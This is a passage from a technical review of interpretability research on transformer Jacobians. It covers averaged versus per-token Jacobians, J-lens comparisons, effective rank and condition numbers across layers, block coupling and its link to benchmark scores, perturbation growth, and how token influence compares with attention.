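For a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, the score is −Σ⁻¹(h − μ), so the average Jacobian equals the regression slope. For any other distribution, the regression slope minus the average Jacobian is E[(f(h) − E[f(h)]) r(h)ᵀ], where r(h) is the true score minus the Gaussian score.

Ostrow and colleagues object that internal vectors in transformers are notoriously non-Gaussian, with a few coordinates that can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Such outliers can strongly affect a regression. Suppose an input x follows a standard Gaussian 99% of the time and is close to 30 or −30 otherwise, and the network returns x limited to the range from −3 to 3. The average derivative is 0.99, because the function's slope is 1 for almost all inputs. The regression slope is only 0.19, because the rare large inputs flatten the line. Without the outliers, both would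 be 0.997.

The objection is a good reason not to treat the lens as a regression, but it does not make the averaged Jacobian wrong as a measure of the average effect. Yan and colleagues also allow for non-Gaussian inputs in their own formula and estimate the resulting error in Qwen3-8B, whereas Ostrow and colleagues do not estimate it. Anthropic's researchers raise the same concern about their template lens, which relies on the same lemma.

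Anthropic's comparison of the J-lens with the tuned lens, whose linear map is trained, provides some evidence about the gap. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two lenses' vectors for the same words were nearly perpendicular. The tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity there, while the J-lens vectors lay in a low-rank subspace. Over roughly the next fifth of the network, the J-lens vectors rotated towards those of the other lenses, and their cosine similarity with the logit lens's vectors reached about 0.7. If averaging derivatives were nearly equivalent to fitting a linear map, we would expect closer agreement in the early layers. But the comparison is not a direct test of Yan and colleagues' claim, because the tuned lens learns to match the predicted next word, while their regression targets the average of the final vectors at the current and later positions.

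The three-factor formula identifies which directions have a large average effect, whatever the distribution of the vectors. The regression account addresses a mostly separate question, which is whether the resulting matrix can also predict the output from the vector. That depends heavily on the distribution.

### Predicting a change and decoding a vector

For a small enough change to a particular text, that text's own Jacobian by definition predicts the effect better than the averaged Jacobian does. For a change δ, the averaged Jacobian's error is (J̄ − J)δ, which stays the same fraction of the effect however small δ becomes.

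The average Jacobian can predict the effect of a large change better than the token's own Jacobian. In the sigmoid example, if the inputs in the corpus are spread evenly between −6 and 6, the average slope is 0.083, while the local slope at 6 is 0.0025. If the input falls from 6 to −6, the output drops by 0.995. The average slope predicts this exactly, while the local slope predicts a drop of only 0.03. The average is exact because the corpus covers the whole path evenly, which real texts may not do. For a small change, the local slope is more accurate. If the input falls from 6 by 0.1, the output drops by 0.00026. The local slope predicts 0.00025, while the average slope predicts 0.0083, which is more than 30 times too large.

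Decoding a vector h with the Jacobian from its own text raises a separate problem. Normalisation ignores changes in a vector's length, so its Jacobian maps its input to zero. If only one attention or feed-forward part remains before the target, the same-position Jacobian therefore leaves h unchanged, and decoding the result gives the same words as the logit lens. In the same case, the Jacobian for a later target position maps h to zero. With more parts in between, the cancellation is usually incomplete.

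Averaging over texts weakens this cancellation. For h = (3, 4), the derivative of root-mean-square normalisation is a multiple of the matrix with rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36), which maps h to zero. For a text with the vector (4, −3), it is the same multiple of the matrix with rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), which leaves h unchanged. The mean of the two matrices is half the identity, so it maps h to half of h. The averaged Jacobian therefore describes the effect of adding h to other texts' vectors, where h changes more than the length. A text's own Jacobian could predict the effects of small interventions better than the average does and still give worse readouts.

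### What researchers have compared so far

No published study appears to have compared a text's own Jacobian with the corpus average on the same tokens, either for decoding vectors or for predicting the effects of interventions. Applied work often uses only the average. *REVEAL* (2026), for example, studies records of AI agents at work using lenses fitted in advance, without computing Jacobians on the records themselves.

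Anthropic's test with 1 to 1,000 texts comes closest to measuring this difference. But even a lens made from one text is an average over all the source and target positions in it, and Anthropic then applied it to other prompts. The test therefore measures how well an average from a small sample works on new text. A per-token Jacobian would have to be computed on the prompt being studied.

Yan and colleagues compared averages over different subsets of source-target pairs in Qwen3-8B, using the same 200 Wikipedia texts each time. Their concept score is the number of layer and position combinations at which the lens ranks an unspoken intermediate concept among its top ten words. Their next-word score is the number of consecutive layers, counting back from the last, at which the lens ranks the correct next word first. The table gives average scores over the six sets of prompts that Anthropic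 used.

| Pairs in the average | Concept score | Next-word score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.71 | 0.94 |
| Largest 50% | 18.60 | 0.98 |
| Largest 20% | 22.14 | 1.00 |
| Largest 10% | 22.00 | 1.00 |
| Largest 1% | 16.45 | 0.98 |
| Same position only | 17.07 | 1.00 |
| Different positions only | 15.02 | 0.63 |

The best subset raised the concept score by 18%, but keeping only the largest 1% of the pairs gave a lower score than using them all. Keeping the largest 10% raised the score from 12.82 to 18.26 on order of operations in arithmetic but lowered it slightly on multi-step questions. In the three-factor theory, selecting large matrices raises the magnitude but does not guarantee coherence. The 1% result may mean that averaging so few pairs leaves too much context-specific variation, or that the very largest Jacobians are unrepresentative. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

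Leaving out the same-position Jacobians worsened both scores. This fits the idea that their shared identity term gives the average a stable component, although these Jacobians also carry much of the information about the next word.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* predicts that errors in the averaged vectors will matter more for interventions than for reading concepts. If the averaged vector for a concept has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the direction that represents the concept in a particular text, removing the component along the averaged vector removes only 64% of the concept and disturbs a perpendicular direction by 48% of the concept's original length. The review notes that a researcher might compensate by pushing harder against the concept, but this would also increase the disturbance.

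A researcher could directly test how well each Jacobian predicts the effect of an intervention without computing full per-token matrices. For each chosen push, one JVP gives the prediction from the text's own Jacobian, and multiplying the push by the stored average Jacobian gives the other prediction. The researcher could then rerun the model with pushes of increasing size to see whether, and at what size, the average becomes more accurate.

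## What have Jacobians of individual tokens shown about trained models?

Several studies have looked for patterns in the Jacobians of trained models. Most of their measurements cover a single block or part of one, where it is practical to compute the full Jacobian for many tokens.

Fernando and Guitchounts computed a Jacobian for every block of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and OLMo 3 7B at the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. They measured OLMo at three stages of training, starting with the random initial weights, to find out which patterns come from training. This gave about 170,000 matrices.

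### How much one block distorts the residual stream

Fernando and Guitchounts calculated each matrix's condition number, which is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. In Llama, the median condition number was about a million in the first five blocks, between 100 and 1,000 in the next 15, and between 100,000 and a million in the last 12. The middle blocks therefore scale different directions most evenly. The highest values are uncertain because float32 rounding can disturb singular values a million times smaller than the largest.

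The participation ratio, which counts how many directions a matrix transmits appreciably, ranged from 9 to 1,860 across layers, so a single block can transmit many directions at comparable strength.

The other statistics mostly describe the mean of the 1,000 matrices for each block. The researchers calculated the "self-alignment" of a mean matrix from the 64 input directions it stretches most and the 64 output directions it sends them to. The score is the share of the output directions that lies within the space spanned by the input directions. For example, if we use one direction instead of 64, diag(2, 1) has a self-alignment of 1 because it stretches (1, 0) most and leaves it pointing the same way. The matrix with rows (0, 1) and (2, 0) has a self-alignment of 0 because it also stretches (1, 0) most but turns it into (0, 2), which is perpendicular. For random directions in a stream of width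 4,096, the expected score is 64/4,096 ≈ 0.016.

| Model | Early blocks | Middle blocks | Late blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

Fernando and Guitchounts describe this as a change from "rotation-dominated" early layers to "near-symmetric" late ones. Most of the symmetry comes from the skip connection. When they subtracted the identity from Llama's matrices, the self-alignment stayed below about 0.20 at every layer. The size of the remaining matrix, as a fraction of the full one, fell from 0.96 to 0.52 with depth. Late blocks look symmetric because their own contribution is small relative to the identity, and the same presumably applies to the untrained model.

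As a shortcut, the researchers ran each block on the last token alone, which changes how much attention contributes to the matrix and so affects this ratio. Running the blocks on the full text could change the numbers in the table, and perhaps the trend.

The eigenvalues of the mean matrices are also evidence of rotation, because about 98% of them were in complex pairs in every model and at every layer. A real eigenvalue is a factor by which a matrix scales some vector without changing its direction. When two eigenvalues form a complex pair, the matrix rotates vectors within a plane while scaling them.

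Most eigenvalues of almost any large matrix without special symmetry come in complex pairs. A d × d matrix of independent Gaussian random numbers has about √(2d/π) real eigenvalues on average, or 51 for d = 4,096, so nearly 99% are in complex pairs. Adding the identity does not change this count. The positions of the eigenvalues are more informative than the fraction that are complex. In the untrained OLMo, they clustered tightly around 1 after the first block, which means very little rotation, and training spread them out.

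### The fall in effective rank over depth

Fernando and Guitchounts next multiplied the blocks' matrices in order to estimate how a change at each layer affects the last layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, they report an effective rank of about 436 for the last block alone and 6.7 for the product of all 32 blocks. The product of Gemma's 42 blocks has an effective rank of 5.9. For OLMo, the full product has an effective rank of about 326 before training and 42 after.

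The effective rank of 436 for Llama is probably much too low, because the program kept only the 512 largest singular values and the effective rank therefore could not exceed 512. A calculation with all the singular values for the last block of the untrained OLMo gave about 4,006. Discarding the smaller values should matter less for the full product, where a few singular values dominate.

The paper describes the trained OLMo's effective rank as two orders of magnitude lower than at initialisation. That is consistent with comparing the trained model's full product with the untrained model's last block. The full products have effective ranks of 42 after training and 326 before, a factor of about eight, although the cut at 512 may have lowered the untrained value.

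Fernando and Guitchounts interpret the result for Llama as meaning that only about seven of 4,096 input directions survive to the end, but effective rank does not quite measure this. A low effective rank means that a few directions have much larger effects than the rest, but the smaller effects may still matter to the prediction. For example, a matrix that stretches one direction by a factor of 100 and leaves the other 4,095 unchanged has an effective rank of only about 20, although it weakens none of them.

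The value of 6.7 also appears to describe a product of mean matrices, not a typical token. The paper reports one value with no spread over texts, and a related test that explicitly uses mean matrices gives 7.1. As with a single mean matrix, a product of means can have a higher or lower effective rank than the products for individual texts.

### Why the product collapses

As a matrix product gains factors, its singular values tend to spread out, so its effective rank should fall somewhat. Fernando and Guitchounts tested whether trained matrices have a specific structure that causes this fall. They used the Schur decomposition, which changes coordinates so that the matrix becomes triangular, with its eigenvalues on the diagonal. The entries above the diagonal can make the matrix stretch some directions strongly even if no eigenvalue is large. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 10) and (0,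 1) has only the eigenvalue 1, but its singular values are about 10.1 and 0.1. Setting the 10 to zero gives the identity, which raises the effective rank from about 1 to 2.

The researchers multiplied all the entries above the diagonal by a constant, then recalculated the full product:

| Model | Entries removed | Trained values | Entries doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
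| OLMo 3 7B | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

(The trained OLMo value differs from the 42 reported elsewhere in the paper.)

Replacing these entries with random matrices of the same size raised the effective rank to 216 in Llama and 349 in OLMo, so their size does not explain the collapse. Keeping the triangular matrices but giving each block a random coordinate system produced an effective rank of 16.5 in Llama and 305 in OLMo. OLMo's collapse therefore depends much more than Llama's on how the coordinate systems of different blocks fit together.

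These controls are good evidence that training gives the mean matrices a structure that concentrates their effects. They do not show that the model needs this structure, because the researchers changed only the matrices and did not run a modified model.

Fernando and Guitchounts also asked which coordinates of the residual stream have the largest effects. They grouped coordinates whose values rise and fall together across texts, and identified "boundary" coordinates linked to several groups. In the untrained OLMo, nudging a boundary coordinate did not have a significantly larger effect than nudging other coordinates at any layer. After training, it did at 24 of 32 layers. Gemma had the opposite pattern at 13 of 42 layers. The differences were moderate, with a median of about a quarter of a standard deviation in OLMo.

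### Block coupling

The Jacobians of different blocks may also resemble one another. Aubry and colleagues examined this in more than 30 models. They ran each model on a full text and linearised each block at the vectors the text produced, following each token through the layers. Their matrices leave out the skip connection.

To compare two blocks' Jacobians, J and J′, they test whether the leading singular vectors of J′ also describe J. Let the columns of U′ and V′ be the K leading output and input directions of J′, and let S be the diagonal matrix of J's K largest singular values. The comparison matrix is

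A = U′ᵀ J V′.

If both Jacobians have the same leading directions in the same order, A equals S. The coupling score is

c = 1 − ‖A − S‖ / (s₁ + … + s_K),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries and s₁ to s_K are the singular values in S. The singular values of J′ do not matter, only its directions.

Aubry and colleagues compared blocks 9 to 16 at the last token of the prompt "What is the capital of France? The capital is". In trained models, A was visibly close to diagonal, so the blocks had similar leading directions. Untrained models showed no such pattern between different blocks. In Pythia 6.9B and 12B, coupling grew throughout training and became strongest between neighbouring blocks.

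In the same study, same-position Jacobians of different tokens were strongly coupled. Among cross-position Jacobians that shared a source or a target, some pairs were coupled and others much less so. This suggests that a token's effect on itself varies less from token to token than its effect on other tokens does.

### Coupling and benchmark performance

Aubry and colleagues averaged the coupling across depth for each model and compared it with the model's average score on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. In a straight-line fit, coupling accounted for 80% of the variation in scores among these models (R² = 0.80). Coupling was a better predictor than the number of parameters, the number of layers or the width.

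The coupling score may partly reflect how even the singular values are, not just alignment. Suppose J has two leading singular values, 3 and 1, and the leading directions of J′ are unrelated to J, so that A is zero. The score is then 1 − √10/4 ≈ 0.21, not zero. With K equal singular values, unrelated directions score 1 − 1/√K. The benchmark comparison set K to a tenth of the model's width, or about 410 for a width of 4,096, which would give a score of 0.95. Unless the plotted scores correct for this, a model with more even singular values would score higher without better alignment.

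Many of the models also belong to the same families, so they are not independent data points. Better training might raise both coupling and benchmark scores even if coupling does not itself help the model. The same relationship appeared in small image classifiers (R² = 0.93), but most of those points are checkpoints from just three training runs. Within a training run, almost any property that grows with training would correlate with accuracy.

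Fernando and Guitchounts found that in Llama, one block's leading output directions overlap with the next block's leading input directions no more than expected by chance. This does not contradict the finding of coupling, because the two studies measure different kinds of alignment. For example, if two blocks both respond most to (1, 0) and turn it into (0, 1), their singular vectors match perfectly, so they are fully coupled, but the first block's output is perpendicular to the input to which the second block responds most.

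To explain why residual-stream vectors grow roughly exponentially with depth, Aubry and colleagues also assume that each block's leading input and output directions are the same, so that successive blocks keep amplifying the same vector. The results conflict more clearly with this assumption, because Llama's blocks have low self-alignment without the skip connection, although this evidence comes from mean matrices of blocks run on one token.

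### Attention, feed-forward layers and normalisation separately

*Chaos in reason* (July 2026) investigates which parts of a block amplify small changes. Gregorio Jaca and colleagues studied a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before answering, and repeated the single-layer analysis on Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters). They computed exact per-token Jacobians for the feed-forward and normalisation layers. For attention, they computed only the largest singular value of the entire sequence's Jacobian, using JVPs and VJPs.

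The largest singular value of the feed-forward Jacobian was above 1 at every layer. The average squared stretch of a randomly oriented change, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the width, was also above 1 except in the first few layers, and it increased towards the end of the network. An approximate formula that uses only the sizes of the weight matrices and the activations came close to the measured values, which could make the quantity much quicker to estimate.

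A feed-forward layer that stretches its input does not necessarily amplify changes to the residual stream, because normalisation comes first. If the entries of the residual stream have a root-mean-square size of 10, normalisation divides a small change by 10 and removes any part that only lengthens the vector. A feed-forward layer that stretches the result fivefold then adds a change half the size of the original.

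For attention, the largest singular value was also above 1 at every layer and grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. If N tokens all attend to one token with the same weight, a small change to that token changes all N outputs equally. The norm of the combined change is √N times that of the change in one output, even though no single output has become more sensitive. The growth therefore does not mean that a typical token has a larger effect in a longer text.

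The study also found that attention is usually spread across multiple tokens, with the entropy of the attention weights between 40% and 80% of its maximum. Freezing attention is nearly exact for a head that gives almost all its weight to one token, so this spread is a reason to expect the attention term to matter in these models.

The researchers added small random perturbations to one token and tracked their size through a complete stack of layers. The perturbations grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle, and shrank in the last layers. The researchers suggest that the model mixes information from the context in the middle layers and then commits to a prediction.

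### From a small change to a different answer

Jaca and colleagues also let the model generate text from slightly different starting vectors. In about 90% of pairs, both runs produced the same tokens for a while, although their internal vectors differed slightly. Then one run produced a different token and the texts quickly diverged. A Jacobian of the forward pass can describe the small differences before this point but not the divergence, because it holds the text fixed.

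The measured distances grew in jumps, and exponential curves generally fitted them poorly, although the researchers regard the divergence as evidence of chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially. The model's answers were sensitive to small changes, but this may be largely because choosing the most likely token turns a tiny difference in logits into a completely different input.

### Per-token influence and attention received

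Attention weights do not directly measure causal influence, although researchers sometimes use them to judge which tokens matter. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello compared attention with causal influence in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (October 2026), using Jacobians from each token's embedding to the logits at every later position.

They define a token's influence as the total size of its Jacobians over all target positions, divided by the total for all tokens. Suppose that in a three-token text, the first token's Jacobians have sizes 2, 1 and 1, the second token's have sizes 3 and 1, and the third token's only Jacobian has size 2. The influences are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

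The researchers averaged the attention each token receives from itself and later positions. They weighted each head's attention by the length of the vector the head writes when it reads the token, then summed across heads. Earlier tokens can affect more positions, so they removed the average effect of position before comparing the two rankings.

Maiorca and colleagues found that the rank correlation between influence and attention in Qwen2.5-0.5B averaged 0.635 across 85 documents. When they took the two measurements from different documents, the correlation was only 0.022. Leaving out the weights for what each head writes reduced the same-document correlation to 0.534. Attention is thus a useful quick guide to influence, but a correlation of 0.635 corresponds to only about 40% of the variance in the ranks. Some of the disagreement could also be sampling error, because Maiorca and colleagues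 estimated the sizes of the Jacobians from random samples.

The relationship follows partly from the value term in each head's derivative. Multiplying this term by the token's vector gives exactly the head's contribution from that token, and the length of that contribution is the weighted attention. The full Jacobian also includes the attention term and the effects of later layers.

### Influence in different models

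Maiorca and colleagues found that the same tokens tend to be influential in different models. Computing the sizes of all the Jacobians for many models would take too long, so for 16 models they used the gradient of the log-probability of the actual next token, which is a weighted combination of the Jacobian's rows. Each model's influence ranking had an average correlation of 0.77 with the consensus of the others. The influence rankings from Mamba and RWKV-4, which have no attention, matched the transformers' attention ranking about as closely as a transformer's influence ranking did. This suggests that influence depends substantially on the text and the prediction task, not just on attention.

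To explain the agreement, they prove that two sufficiently smooth models with similar logits must have similar influence rankings, under certain conditions on how predictions depend on earlier tokens. The theorem requires the logits to remain similar after small changes to a token's embedding. Training on text does not directly ensure this, because the changed embeddings usually do not correspond to any token.

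In a test on 26 pairs of models that use the same tokens, pairs with more similar logits had more similar influence rankings, as the theorem predicts. The test measured the logits only on unmodified texts, so it supports the general idea but doesn't check the theorem's stronger condition. The documents were mostly English and no longer than 2,048 tokens.

### Where the findings agree

The four studies differentiate different functions and then summarise the matrices differently:

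| Study | Part differentiated | Other tokens present | Skip connection | Main summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernando and Guitchounts | One block at a time | No | Included | Self-alignment and effective rank |
| Aubry and colleagues | One block at a time | Yes | Left out | Similarity of leading directions |
| *Chaos in reason* | Parts of a block | Yes, for attention | Left out | Amount of stretching |
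| Maiorca and colleagues | Whole model | Yes | Included | Total size for each source token |

Only Fernando and Guitchounts measured how many directions a Jacobian transmits through the whole network. They report that their result agrees with Golden's detached Jacobians, which hold attention weights and other factors constant and have a stable rank close to 1. They call this agreement strong evidence that transformers progressively narrow the range of directions that affect the output.

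The two results support each other, because Golden's method includes the full text and does not average over texts, while Fernando and Guitchounts do not freeze the feed-forward gates or normalisation. However, stable rank and effective rank both square the singular values, so a few strongly amplified directions can make either measure small. The agreement is therefore better evidence that a few directions dominate than that the model discards the others.

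*Chaos in reason* also reports low dimensionality, but it estimates the dimension of the set traced out by the last-layer vectors of successive tokens. That can't confirm that the Jacobian has low effective rank, because vectors along a line form a set of dimension 1 even if the Jacobian at every point stretches all directions equally.

The same paper compares the growth and later shrinking of perturbations with the change towards symmetry that Fernando and Guitchounts found. This connection is loose too, because symmetry and rank don't determine whether perturbations grow or shrink. Twice the identity matrix and half the identity matrix are both symmetric and have full rank, but one doubles every perturbation and the other halves it.

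The 768 matrices that Ostrow and colleagues computed are better suited to checking the effective rank, because they are exact Jacobians on full texts. They run from the middle block to the next token, so they would test the narrowing over the second half of the network for the effect of one position on another. A same-position Jacobian could have a much higher effective rank, because the skip connection adds an identity term.

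The choice of derivative clearly matters for symmetry, because subtracting the identity removes most of the effect in Llama's late layers. It matters less for the explanation of the low effective rank. When Fernando and Guitchounts subtracted the identity, removed the entries above the diagonal from what remained and then added the identity back, the effective rank rose 7.7-fold in Llama, compared with 6.4-fold when they modified the full matrix. They did not similarly compare isolated blocks with blocks in context.
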